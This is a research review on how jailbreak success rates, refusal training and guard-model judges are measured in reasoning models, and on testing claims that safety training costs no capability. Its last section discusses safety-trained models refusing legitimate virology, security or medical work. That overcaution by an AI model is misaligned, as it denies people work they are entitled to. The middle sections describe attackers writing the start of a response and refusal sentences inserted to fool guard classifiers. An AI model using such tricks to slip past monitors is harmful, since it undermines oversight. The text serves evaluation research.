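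Trained refusal suits harms that depend more on context, because the model can explain its decision and offer safe help, while a filter can only stop the response. A company that hosts its own reasoning model has good reason to use both. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 10% of jailbreaks and the filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. But if the jailbreaks that get past the model also tend to get past the filter, the rate could be several times higher. The developer therefore needs to attack the model and filter together, because testing them separately can't reveal shared weaknesses.

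## How is risk reduction measured, and does it hold across model sizes?

A developer's choice of trained refusal, a filter or both depends on measured failure rates. Those rates vary with what a study counts, how many prompts it uses and which judge it uses. The same results can suggest both that safety training does less for larger models and that it works about equally well at every size.

### What the scores count

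The simplest measure takes one answer per request. If s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, then for N requests:

safety rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

attack success rate = 1 − safety rate

When a study samples several answers to each request, the attack success rate usually means the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer within K tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that this differs from the share of answers that are harmful. If a model gives one harmful answer in 100 tries to every request, its attack success rate over those 100 tries is 100%, even though only 1% of its answers are harmful.

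A graded score also measures how much an answer helps. Souly and colleagues set the StrongREJECT score to zero for any refusal because a model that answers an irrelevant question instead can still seem specific and convincing. They weighted the specificity and convincingness ratings equally because a simple rule seemed more likely to work on jailbreaks they had not tested.

Two models can have the same average graded score but different attack success rates. Suppose that model A fully answers 20 of 100 harmful requests, scoring 1 on each, and refuses the rest. Model B refuses 20 and gives vague answers to the other 80, scoring 0.25 on each. Both average 0.20. If any score above zero counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate is 20% for A and 80% for B. If only scores above 0.5 count, it is 20% for A and 0% for B.

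Safe@k is stricter than a safety rate, because a request counts only if all k sampled answers are safe:

Safe@k = requests with k safe answers in k tries ÷ requests tested

Safe@k is one minus the attack success rate over k tries, given the same prompts and judge. It also shows whether failures cluster on the same requests. Suppose two models each answer 10 requests five times and give 5 harmful answers out of 50, so that Safe@1 is 90% for both. Safe@5 is 50% for the model if its failures fall on five different requests, but 90% if they all fall on the same request.

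Think@k applies the same rule to the chain of thought, which has to identify the risk correctly in all k tries. Sun and colleagues report both measures on the 2,000-item benchmark from *Beyond Safe Answers* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). For the full DeepSeek-R1, Safe@1 was 94.6%, Think@1 was 38.0% and Think@k was 16.2%. Most of its answers were safe, but its reasoning often missed or misjudged the danger. Harmless reasoning can also score low. For example, a chain of thought that consists only of "I should not answer this question!" contains nothing dangerous but fails to identify the risk.

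To measure harmful reasoning, a judge has to look for harmful content in the chain of thought. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, count a response as unsafe if the reasoning or the answer contains harmful content. They tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmful reasoning | Harmful answer | Either | Harmful answer with reasoning off |
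|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Average | 10.9% | 10.8% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

Li and colleagues report that reasoning raises Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful responses by a factor of 3.1 when both reasoning and answers are counted, and by 1.9 when only answers are. On average, reasoning adds 7.0 percentage points by the first measure and 1.5 by the second, so most of the increase comes from harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer.

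All these scores describe a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. Harm in the world depends on more than that:

expected harm = sum over kinds of request of (how often people make it × chance of a harmful answer × chance that the answer leads to harm × severity)

A safety test estimates only how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, and only for requests similar to those in the test. A model could halve its attack success rate by refusing to reproduce song lyrics while still helping with weapons. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends reporting severity and the effort an attack takes separately from the success rate.

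### STAR-1 and the diminishing return

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models on STAR-1, their set of 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. The average safety rate across four tests rose by 54.5 percentage points for the smallest model and 27.7 for the largest. They call this a "diminishing return" and suggest that larger models are safer to begin with.

The decline looks different when the starting rates are included:

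| Distilled model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 64.2% | 9.7% | 54.5 points | 84.9% |
| 7B | 54.6% | 6.7% | 47.9 points | 87.7% |
| 8B | 44.3% | 5.4% | 38.9 points | 87.8% |
| 14B | 35.5% | 4.4% | 31.1 points | 87.6% |
| 32B | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 points | 87.7% |

Training reduced the share of unsafe answers from the 32-billion-parameter model from 31.6% to 3.9%, an absolute reduction of 27.7 points and a relative reduction of 87.7%. This model could not have improved by 54.5 points, because only 31.6% of its answers were unsafe before training. Training removed about seven eighths of the unsafe answers at every size except the smallest, where it removed slightly less.

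Absolute reductions measure how many harmful answers the training prevents. Per 1,000 harmful requests like those in the tests, it prevents 545 for the smallest model and 277 for the largest. Relative reductions are better for comparing a method's strength across models with different starting rates. But the decision to release a model should depend mainly on the rate of harmful answers that remains after training, which is 97 per 1,000 requests for the smallest model and 39 for the largest.

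Relative reductions become unstable when the starting rate is low. If a model gives two harmful answers in 313 before training and one after, the relative reduction is 50%, but the difference is a single answer. The abstract of the STAR-1 paper reports "an average 40% improvement", which is the average of the five absolute reductions. The average relative reduction is about 87%.

The steady 88% is an average of different trends, as two of the four tests show. WildChat consists of harmful requests from real conversations with ChatGPT.

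| Distilled model | WildJailbreak: absolute | WildJailbreak: relative | WildChat: absolute | WildChat: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.6 points | 68% | 34.3 points | 73% |
| 7B | 37.6 points | 75% | 30.0 points | 72% |
| 8B | 39.6 points | 85% | 18.4 points | 58% |
| 14B | 32.8 points | 82% | 12.9 points | 58% |
| 32B | 35.2 points | 85% | 11.6 points | 58% |

On WildJailbreak, the risk reduction doesn't shrink as models get larger by either measure. On WildChat, it shrinks by both, so training seems to have helped the larger models less on requests from real users. Neither "diminishing return" nor "88% at every size" therefore describes all the tests.

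These models also differ in what they were built on. DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on versions of Qwen specialised for mathematics, the 14- and 32-billion ones on general versions of Qwen, and the 8-billion one on Llama. The larger models' lower starting rates could partly reflect these base models rather than size.

Comparing reductions between studies is even riskier. Wang and colleagues found that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 63.9% of StrongREJECT requests. Sun and colleagues found only 47.9%, although both teams used Llama-Guard as the judge. A method that removed every harmful answer would therefore show a reduction 16 points larger in the first study. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest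 on comparisons like this, between rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

### What a small test can miss

Some results look perfect only because the test is short. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three small models to resist jailbreaks and tested them on requests from AdvBench. Several attack success rates were 0% and the rest were multiples of 2%, which suggests the test had only 50 prompts.

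If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to report the largest p for which this chance is still 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails on none of 50 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. For n prompts, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, or about 1% for the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Near-duplicate prompts provide less evidence than these figures imply, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others.

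A low failure rate can also add up when a user keeps asking. If each try has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer:

chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 2%, the chance over 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested Llama 2-7B, an older chat model, on 50 harmful requests sent without any disguise. With one try each, the judge found no harmful answers. With 100 tries each, it found at least one for half of the requests. A 0.7% chance of a harmful answer on each try could explain both results. About half of the requests would get a harmful answer within 100 tries, but a single pass through all 50 would find none about 70% of the time. In reality, the chance must differ between requests, since some are easier to refuse than others.

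Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it would flag at least one of 100 safe answers for 63% of requests. In this experiment, the judge flagged a harmful answer for 50% of requests, and the researchers found one for 42% in an informal reading, so most of the increase was probably real. But a search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as harmful.

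The STAR-1 figures don't cover this risk because Wang and colleagues used only each model's single most likely output. A deployed model usually samples from several possible outputs.

### When the judge mistakes refusal for safety

Phrase matching can mislead even without repeated tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching but 2.7% according to a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

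Better instructions help a judge model agree with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods that used the same underlying model, and their agreement with human labels differed substantially. The two best methods, StrongREJECT and JADES, break the judgment into parts instead of asking for a single verdict. JADES, which divides each harmful request into smaller criteria, had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on the paper's two datasets.

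Guard models have a more specific weakness that matters for refusal training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined guard training data and found that one dataset, WildGuardMix, labeled all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, even when harmful help follows it.

To test this, Feng and colleagues took responses already labelled harmful and inserted a refusal sentence, leaving the harmful content intact. They tried three refusal sentences on each response. In 37.7% of cases, at least one of them led WildGuard, a guard trained on that dataset, to change its verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences that didn't refuse anything changed the verdict in only 0.7% of cases.

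Llama-Guard 3 has the same weakness. Its 1-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on up to 39.1% of the harmful responses, depending on the dataset and where the sentence appeared. The 8-billion-parameter version, which Shi and colleagues used as their judge, was on average 7.5 percentage points less vulnerable. Even without any inserted text, five guards that the paper examines in detail caught only 65% to 76% of the harmful responses.

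A judge that misses harmful answers can understate the absolute reduction in risk without changing the relative reduction. Suppose training cuts a model's true rate of harmful answers from 60% to 10%, and the judge misses a quarter of harmful answers both before and after training but never flags safe ones. The measured rate falls from 45% to 7.5%. The absolute reduction shrinks from 50 points to 37.5, but the relative reduction is still 83%.

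This no longer holds if training changes how the judge errs. Suppose the trained model begins many of its harmful answers with an apology, and the judge misses half of them. The measured rate falls to 5%, and the relative reduction rises to 89%, although the model is no safer than before. Feng and colleagues inserted the refusals artificially, so their experiment can't show how often this happens in studies of safety training. A sensible check would be to have people read a sample of the answers the judge labeled safe before and after training.

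Running the same judge several times would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues took a majority vote over nine runs of Qwen3Guard, another guard model. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors vary randomly from run to run, nine votes raise its accuracy to 98%. But if it mistakes a harmful response for a safe one because the response includes an apology, all nine votes are likely to be wrong.

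### From 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters

SAVeR², the reinforcement learning method with four rewards, covers the widest range of model sizes. Sun and colleagues summarise safety for three distilled models as an average of eight scores. They report an average of 65.80 for the 14-billion-parameter model before training, but its eight scores add up to 486.38, an average of 60.80.

They also print 66.49 as the harmonic mean of this average and the model's general ability score of 73.35. That is correct if the average is 60.80 but not if it is 65.80, so 65.80 is almost certainly a misprint. With the correct average, the gain at this size is 33.5 points instead of 28.5. The averages for the other two sizes match the scores in their rows, and the gains are 51.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 48.8 at 7 billion.

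These averages also mix different measures. Six of the eight scores measure answer safety, and the other two are Think@1 and a combination of Think@1 and Safe@1. The table lists them separately, with reductions calculated from unrounded figures. For the 671-billion-parameter model, the answer-safety figures come only from Beyond Safe Answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Think@1 before | After |
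|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 61.6 points | 98% | 11.0% | 30.6% |
| Distilled 7B | 50.7% | 2.3% | 48.4 points | 96% | 24.6% | 77.9% |
| Distilled 14B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 32.5 points | 98% | 38.4% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 5.4% | 1.2% | 4.2 points | 78% | 38.0% | 73.0% |

In the three distilled models' answers, as in STAR-1's averages, the absolute risk reduction shrinks as model size increases, while the relative reduction stays fairly constant. The models' reasoning doesn't follow this pattern. After training, the smallest model gave safe answers to 95.8% of the items in Beyond Safe Answers but identified the risk in only 30.6%. This model had the most room to improve, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result. It seems to have learned to refuse without learning to recognise what was wrong with the request.

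The Think@1 score reported for the 7-billion-parameter model may be slightly too high, since the published score combining it with Safe@1 implies a Think@1 of about 72.5%. Either figure is more than twice the smallest model's.

For the 671-billion-parameter model, Safe@k rose from 88.9% to 96.0% and Think@k from 16.2% to 53.6%. This is rare evidence that refusal training can improve a very large reasoning model, but it is narrower than the phrase "from 1.5B to 671B" suggests, because the main comparison at this size covers only one safety benchmark and one test of general knowledge. Sun and colleagues also used 1,000 training prompts for the smallest model, 2,000 and 3,000 for the next two, and 15,000 for the largest, so any benefit of size can't be separated from the benefit of more data.

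### Do small models pay more?

A small model might have less capacity to learn refusal without losing other skills. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the AdvSafe method on eight reasoning models. They collected 1,000 disguised requests that had fooled a strong teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher then wrote reasoning that identified the hidden purpose, explained how the disguise had worked and set out a defence, followed by a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned each model on these examples.

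The explanations accounted for most of the risk reduction. When Shen and colleagues trained the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on the same requests with only the refusals, the average attack success rate fell slightly, from 66.7% to 62.6%. With the full explanations it fell to 6.7%, and leaving out any one of the explanations' three parts raised it to at least 30%.

The harm figures below are averages over four tests. The last column averages four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It omits AIME 2024, where scores swung by up to 20 points because the test has only 30 problems.

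| Model | Harmful answers before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.9% | 10.4% | 53.6 points | 84% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.1% | 7.1% | 36.0 points | 84% | −3.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.9% | 3.8% | 22.2 points | 85% | −0.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 3.2% | 19.7 points | 86% | −1.8 points |
| Distilled 1.5B | 79.2% | 27.8% | 51.4 points | 65% | +2.6 points |
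| Distilled 7B | 66.7% | 6.7% | 60.0 points | 90% | −0.3 points |
| Distilled 8B | 62.2% | 10.1% | 52.1 points | 84% | +1.8 points |
| Distilled 14B | 56.9% | 20.6% | 36.3 points | 64% | +0.3 points |

The Qwen3 models follow the pattern of STAR-1's averages almost exactly, though the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have identical starting scores on two of the four harm tests, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. DeepSeek's distilled models don't follow the pattern. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model still gave three times as many harmful answers as the 7-billion one, although it gave fewer before training. Shen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model as their default, so their training settings may suit it better.

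The two smallest Qwen3 models lost the most skill. Qwen3-0.6B lost 10.5 points on grade-school mathematics and 6.5 on a general knowledge test with about 12,000 questions, which is far too much to be chance. But the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on every skill test, so small size alone can't be the cause. Shen and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's distilled models already reason in the style of their teacher, while Qwen3 models have to adapt to it. If so, the mismatch is the same for all four Qwen3 models but harms the smallest ones more.

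The paper's comparison with other methods is less reliable than its comparison of model sizes. With the paper's version of STAR-1, which used LoRA, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 47.6% of StrongREJECT requests. The original STAR-1 study updated all the parameters and reduced the rate to 1.0%.

Shi and colleagues provide further evidence that small models can become safer without losing much. Their method, EASE, trains ordinary instruct models in two stages. The model first learns safety reasoning from a reasoning model. It then learns to use that reasoning only on the kinds of disguised request that had fooled it, and to answer other requests directly.

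| Instruct model | WildJailbreak, harmful: before | After refusal training | After EASE | Grade-school mathematics: before | After EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 6.9% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 3.4% | 70.2% | 69.8% |

The largest loss on any of three general tests was 1.1 points. The training data included 1,750 ordinary tasks, which probably helped protect performance on these tests. The models never used safety reasoning on them. The WildJailbreak results may be somewhat inflated, because the second stage took its disguised requests from WildJailbreak's training set.

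The best teacher for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model. Its examples worked better than those from the larger 32-billion one or the full DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues think that a small model struggles to follow reasoning far more complex than its own. But the distilled 7-billion-parameter model was a poor teacher because its safety reasoning was too weak. So a failure to make a small model safer may be partly due to the choice of teacher.

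### Separating size from family and training

Larger models don't always start out safer. Lee and colleagues also applied ThinkSafe, in which a model writes its own safe training examples, to two larger Qwen3 models. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 17.4% to 3.0% at 14 billion parameters and from 19.7% to 5.6% at 32 billion. Both rates fell by about 14 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 83% for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. Average reasoning scores changed by less than half a point.

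The effect of reasoning on safety may not change steadily with model size either. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning increased risk in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, reduced it in mid-sized models and increased it again in the 235-billion-parameter model. The mid-sized result is hard to reconcile with the SorryBench results, where reasoning made Qwen3-32B less safe even when only its answers counted. SorryBench contains many jailbreaks, and *SafeRBench* also grades how easily someone could act on a response, so the two studies may measure different weaknesses.

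Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They found no consistent relationship between size and safety. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, but the larger Gemma model was safer.

Li and colleagues rank models by their worst case, which may explain why their results appear to contradict those of STAR-1, in which larger distilled models started out safer. For each test, they take the highest attack success rate across several conditions, including some in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's response. A larger model may refuse plain requests more reliably and still be easier to steer when an attacker writes that beginning. The trends within families are also weak evidence, since some families, such as Gemma and GPT-OSS,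 have only two models in the comparison.

Comparisons at a fixed size give better evidence about training. The two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B share a base model, but developers trained one to follow instructions directly and the other to reason. The reasoning version was among the three safest of the 32 models, well ahead of the other. Distillation, however, made Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct less safe. When Li and colleagues added misleading text to the end of AdvBench requests, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original model and 58.6% of the time against the version DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning data, a difference of about 51 percentage points. The smallest and largest models in the STAR-1 tests differed by only 33 points before safety training, though those tests used different prompts and a different judge.

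## How can a claim of no capability loss be tested?

To support a claim of no capability loss, researchers have to say how large a loss would matter and then show that the real loss is smaller. Many papers on safety training report that reasoning was preserved, usually because average scores barely changed or no drop was statistically significant, but both can happen when a model has lost a good deal of skill.

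### "No significant drop" and "no worse than a margin"

Suppose a model solves 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before safety training and 14 after it. The estimated loss is 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 22 points to a loss of 29. The drop is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a loss of 25 points, half the model's original score.

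A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it when a new drug has some advantage, such as fewer side effects, and they want to show that it works nearly as well as the old one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the same test for comparing a new model with a reference model. Before running anything, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They then test both models and check whether the whole interval lies below the margin:

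average loss + 1.96 × standard error < margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this rule with a margin of 2 points. With a margin of 3, the AIME result fails badly because the upper limit of its interval is 29. A much larger test might find a loss of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.5, which gives an interval from 0.5 to 2.5. The model would then pass with a margin of 3, even though the loss is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example of a significant difference within the margin. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the paper's rather generous margin of 10.

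The margin depends on how much capability loss people would tolerate for the sake of safety, so it can't be determined statistically. One way to choose it is to consider how much capability the model gained from reasoning training. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the gain averaged 22.6 points, so a 3-point margin would protect about 87% of it.

Stated margins are rare in the neighbouring field of model compression, which aims to make models need fewer resources to run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a margin set in advance or came with the question-by-question results needed to check it.

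### How many questions a test needs

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can't even register a smaller change. If a model's accuracy is 50%, the standard error of one run is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points

The number of questions needed for a reliable comparison is approximately:

questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ margin²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power (an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion). For two independent sets of answers at 50% accuracy, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With a margin of 3 points, the formula gives about 4,400 questions per model, nearly 150 times as many as AIME 2024 contains. The same number is needed to detect a real 3-point loss or, when there is no loss, to show that any loss is below 3 points. Halving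 the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

Researchers can reduce it in two ways. Pairing means giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, so that variation in difficulty largely cancels out. Repeated sampling means averaging several answers to each question, which reduces the luck in any single answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends both, and works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, luck contributes 1/6 to the variance of each model's score and difficulty contributes 1/12. Suppose also that the two models' chances on each question have a correlation of 0.9. A 3-point margin then requires roughly these numbers of questions:

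| | 1 answer per question | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 4,400 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Paired | 3,100 | 440 | 170 |

Pairing alone helps only modestly here because most of the variation comes from randomness in the answers. Combining pairing with ten answers per question reduces the number of questions needed tenfold, to 440, but that still requires 4,400 answers per model.

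Measurements on real models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The difference was 11 points without either technique, 8 with one of them, and 2 to 4 with both.

Pairing helps more when the two models rarely disagree. In Singh's collection of compressed models, the typical model and its original differed in correctness on only 4.8% of GPQA questions. At that rate, V is 0.048, and a 3-point margin needs about 420 questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, enough for a margin of about 4.4 points. Safety training may well change more answers than compression does, so developers would have to measure the rate for their own models.

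Singh also gives tables of the sample sizes required to show that two models are equivalent, meaning that neither is better than the other by more than the margin. But the formula behind the tables gives 80% power only for a one-sided test like the one described here. At those sizes, the two-sided test needed to show equivalence passes only about 60% of the time when the models really are equal.

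NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, asking each model each of AIME's 30 problems about 97 times would be enough to test for a 3-point loss on those problems, but 30 problems are too small a sample to test for the same loss in competition mathematics as a whole.

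Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that a model gives its most likely answer, is not a substitute for repeated sampling. Miller points out that this turns a 60% chance of success into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. In one of the paper's examples, it triples the part of the variance that averaging repeated answers can't remove.

### Losses that averages conceal

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a paired test that counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If training did not affect accuracy, each of these questions is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. They used the test on a compressed Llama model whose accuracy had fallen by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. The drop looked like noise when they treated the two models' scores as independent, but the paired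 test put the probability of such a result by chance at about 1 in 60,000.

Papers on safety training rarely publish the question-by-question results this test needs. Their tables still allow a cruder check, which divides each drop by its standard error, calculated as if the two runs were independent. A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column gives the change in average score across the reasoning or general tests in each comparison.

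| Model and safety training | Test | Before | After | Correct answers lost | Drop ÷ standard error | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 8B, SAFEPATH | MATH-500 | 90.4% | 84.0% | 32 of 500 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| Distilled 8B, reminder without training | MATH-500 | 90.4% | 80.6% | 49 of 500 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Distilled 7B, SAVeR² | LiveCodeBench | 39.8% | 33.7% | 10 of 166 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
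| Distilled 7B, AdvSafe | MATH-500 | 86.2% | 82.4% | 19 of 500 | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, refusals without reasoning | LiveCodeBench | 63.9% | 25.9% | 63 of 166 | 7.5 | −13.2 |
| Distilled 32B, refusals without reasoning | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 52.2% | 200 of 500 | 15.8 | −19.1 |

Jeung and colleagues write that SAFEPATH improves safety without sacrificing reasoning performance, but the 8-billion-parameter model's drop on MATH-500 is too large to attribute to sampling chance. Given the published scores, at most 80 answers went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If fewer answers changed, the same net loss of 32 would be even less likely. The model also scored slightly below the versions trained with DirectRefusal and SafeChain on this test, even though those versions did worse on average.

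The training-free reminder shows more clearly how an average can hide a loss. With the reminder, the same model scored almost 10 points lower on MATH-500, the same on AIME, and 8 points higher on GPQA. The GPQA gain is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but it offsets most of the MATH-500 loss in the average.

SAVeR²'s 6-point drop on LiveCodeBench is nearly as large as SAFEPATH's on MATH-500, but LiveCodeBench has a third as many questions, and the interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 16. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes Sun and colleagues' claim to have removed the safety tax. Publishing the results for each problem could show whether the drop is significant. In a paired test, it would be if the two versions' results differed on no more than 20 of the 166 problems.

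Another drop in the same paper is less likely to be due to chance. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose by half a point, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.7% to 64.6%. The standard versions of MMLU have at least 12,000 questions, so if Sun and colleagues used a full version, the drop is about five standard errors.

The AdvSafe results also show that the size of a drop is weak evidence by itself. Shen and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500, which chance could explain, and 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evidence for the smaller loss is slightly stronger, at 2.0 standard errors, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. The model's average score still rose because it did better on AIME and grade-school mathematics.

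The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and both losses are far larger than chance would explain. The average scores also fell sharply, so they did not hide the losses, but a study with fewer tests could easily have missed them. After training on refusals without reasoning, Qwen3-14B still scored 80.8% on AIME, the same as before, and lost only 1.8 points on MATH-500. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost 40 points on MATH-500, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. Perhaps the models learned to skip their reasoning on only some kinds of problem, which could be checked by measuring the lengths of their responses.

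Training on the data that Zhang and colleagues recommend also lowered the distilled 8-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 56.4%, or 2.4 standard errors, and its average score by 5.3 points. Their conclusion that reasoning stayed largely intact fits two of their other three models better than this one.

A claim that safety training preserves reasoning in general should therefore pass a non-inferiority test on every benchmark it covers. Even a model that has lost nothing has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all of five independent tests with 80% power each. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 70% more questions in each test.

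### What the error bars leave out

These standard errors account only for the choice of questions and random variation in the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, SAFEPATH's drop would be 1.2 to 1.8 standard errors instead of 3.0, while the two largest drops in the table would remain well beyond chance. The correction may be smaller for mathematics problems with fixed answers than for tests that rely on a judge. But Kübler and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models' accuracy shifted by up to 9% after changes that should, in theory, have made no difference, such as running a model on different hardware.

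The test set-up can affect scores more than the safety training does. Before any safety training, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored between 86.2% and 94.8% on MATH-500 in these four papers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.4% in Jeung and colleagues' tests and 63.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's score on grade-school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%. Safety training can alter how a model presents its answers, so a strict extraction rule could make a change of format look like a loss of reasoning. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would help to distinguish the two.

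Training also varies from run to run. Singh compared two compression methods five times, each time with a different random sample of calibration text for both methods. In 5 of 8 comparisons, the sample determined which method scored higher. A safety method that passes after one training run might fail after another, so a claim about the method, rather than about one trained model, needs several runs.

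### Skills that the usual tests miss

The main comparisons in these four papers cover mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, mostly through short questions with checkable answers. People also use reasoning models for many other tasks, and safety training could make a model worse at some of them without lowering its usual benchmark scores.

Long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, are a concern because small errors add up. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, lowering its reliability from 99.5% to 99% per step cuts its success rate from 78% to 61%. A test of single steps would need a great many questions to detect that half-point drop.

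Agentic tests are expensive, so they tend to be small. Wang notes that leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench had fewer than 100. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that must follow set policies, tried to show non-inferiority with 15 tasks and a margin of 10 points. Four of its six comparisons failed because their intervals were too wide. Two runs of the same configuration gave differences of −13.3 and +13.3 points. With the variances from Miller's example, a 10-point margin would require about 275 tasks attempted once each, or about 40 tasks attempted ten times each. Repeating attempts is therefore a sensible way to use a small set of tasks, provided the tasks are varied.

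Safety training particularly risks making models refuse legitimate work in security, biology and medicine, because this work shares so much vocabulary with harmful requests. A general test can easily miss this loss. Suppose that a model answers 80% of virology questions correctly, and that after safety training it refuses 30% of them at random. Its virology accuracy falls to 56%, but if virology makes up 1% of a general knowledge test, the overall score falls by only 0.24 points. A separate set of 100 virology questions would be enough to show the loss. Multiple-choice questions are still a poor measure of whether a model can help a professional with real work, which usually takes experts to judge.

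Instruction following is easier to test. IFEval, a common benchmark, uses instructions that a program can check, such as writing an answer of a certain length. Compressed models typically differed from their originals on about 5% of its questions. If safety training had a similar effect, a test with a 3-point margin would need about 450 questions, and IFEval has roughly 540. Training that teaches a fixed opening or a safety check could plausibly make a model worse at following a requested format, so IFEval would be a useful addition to most studies and would take little extra work.

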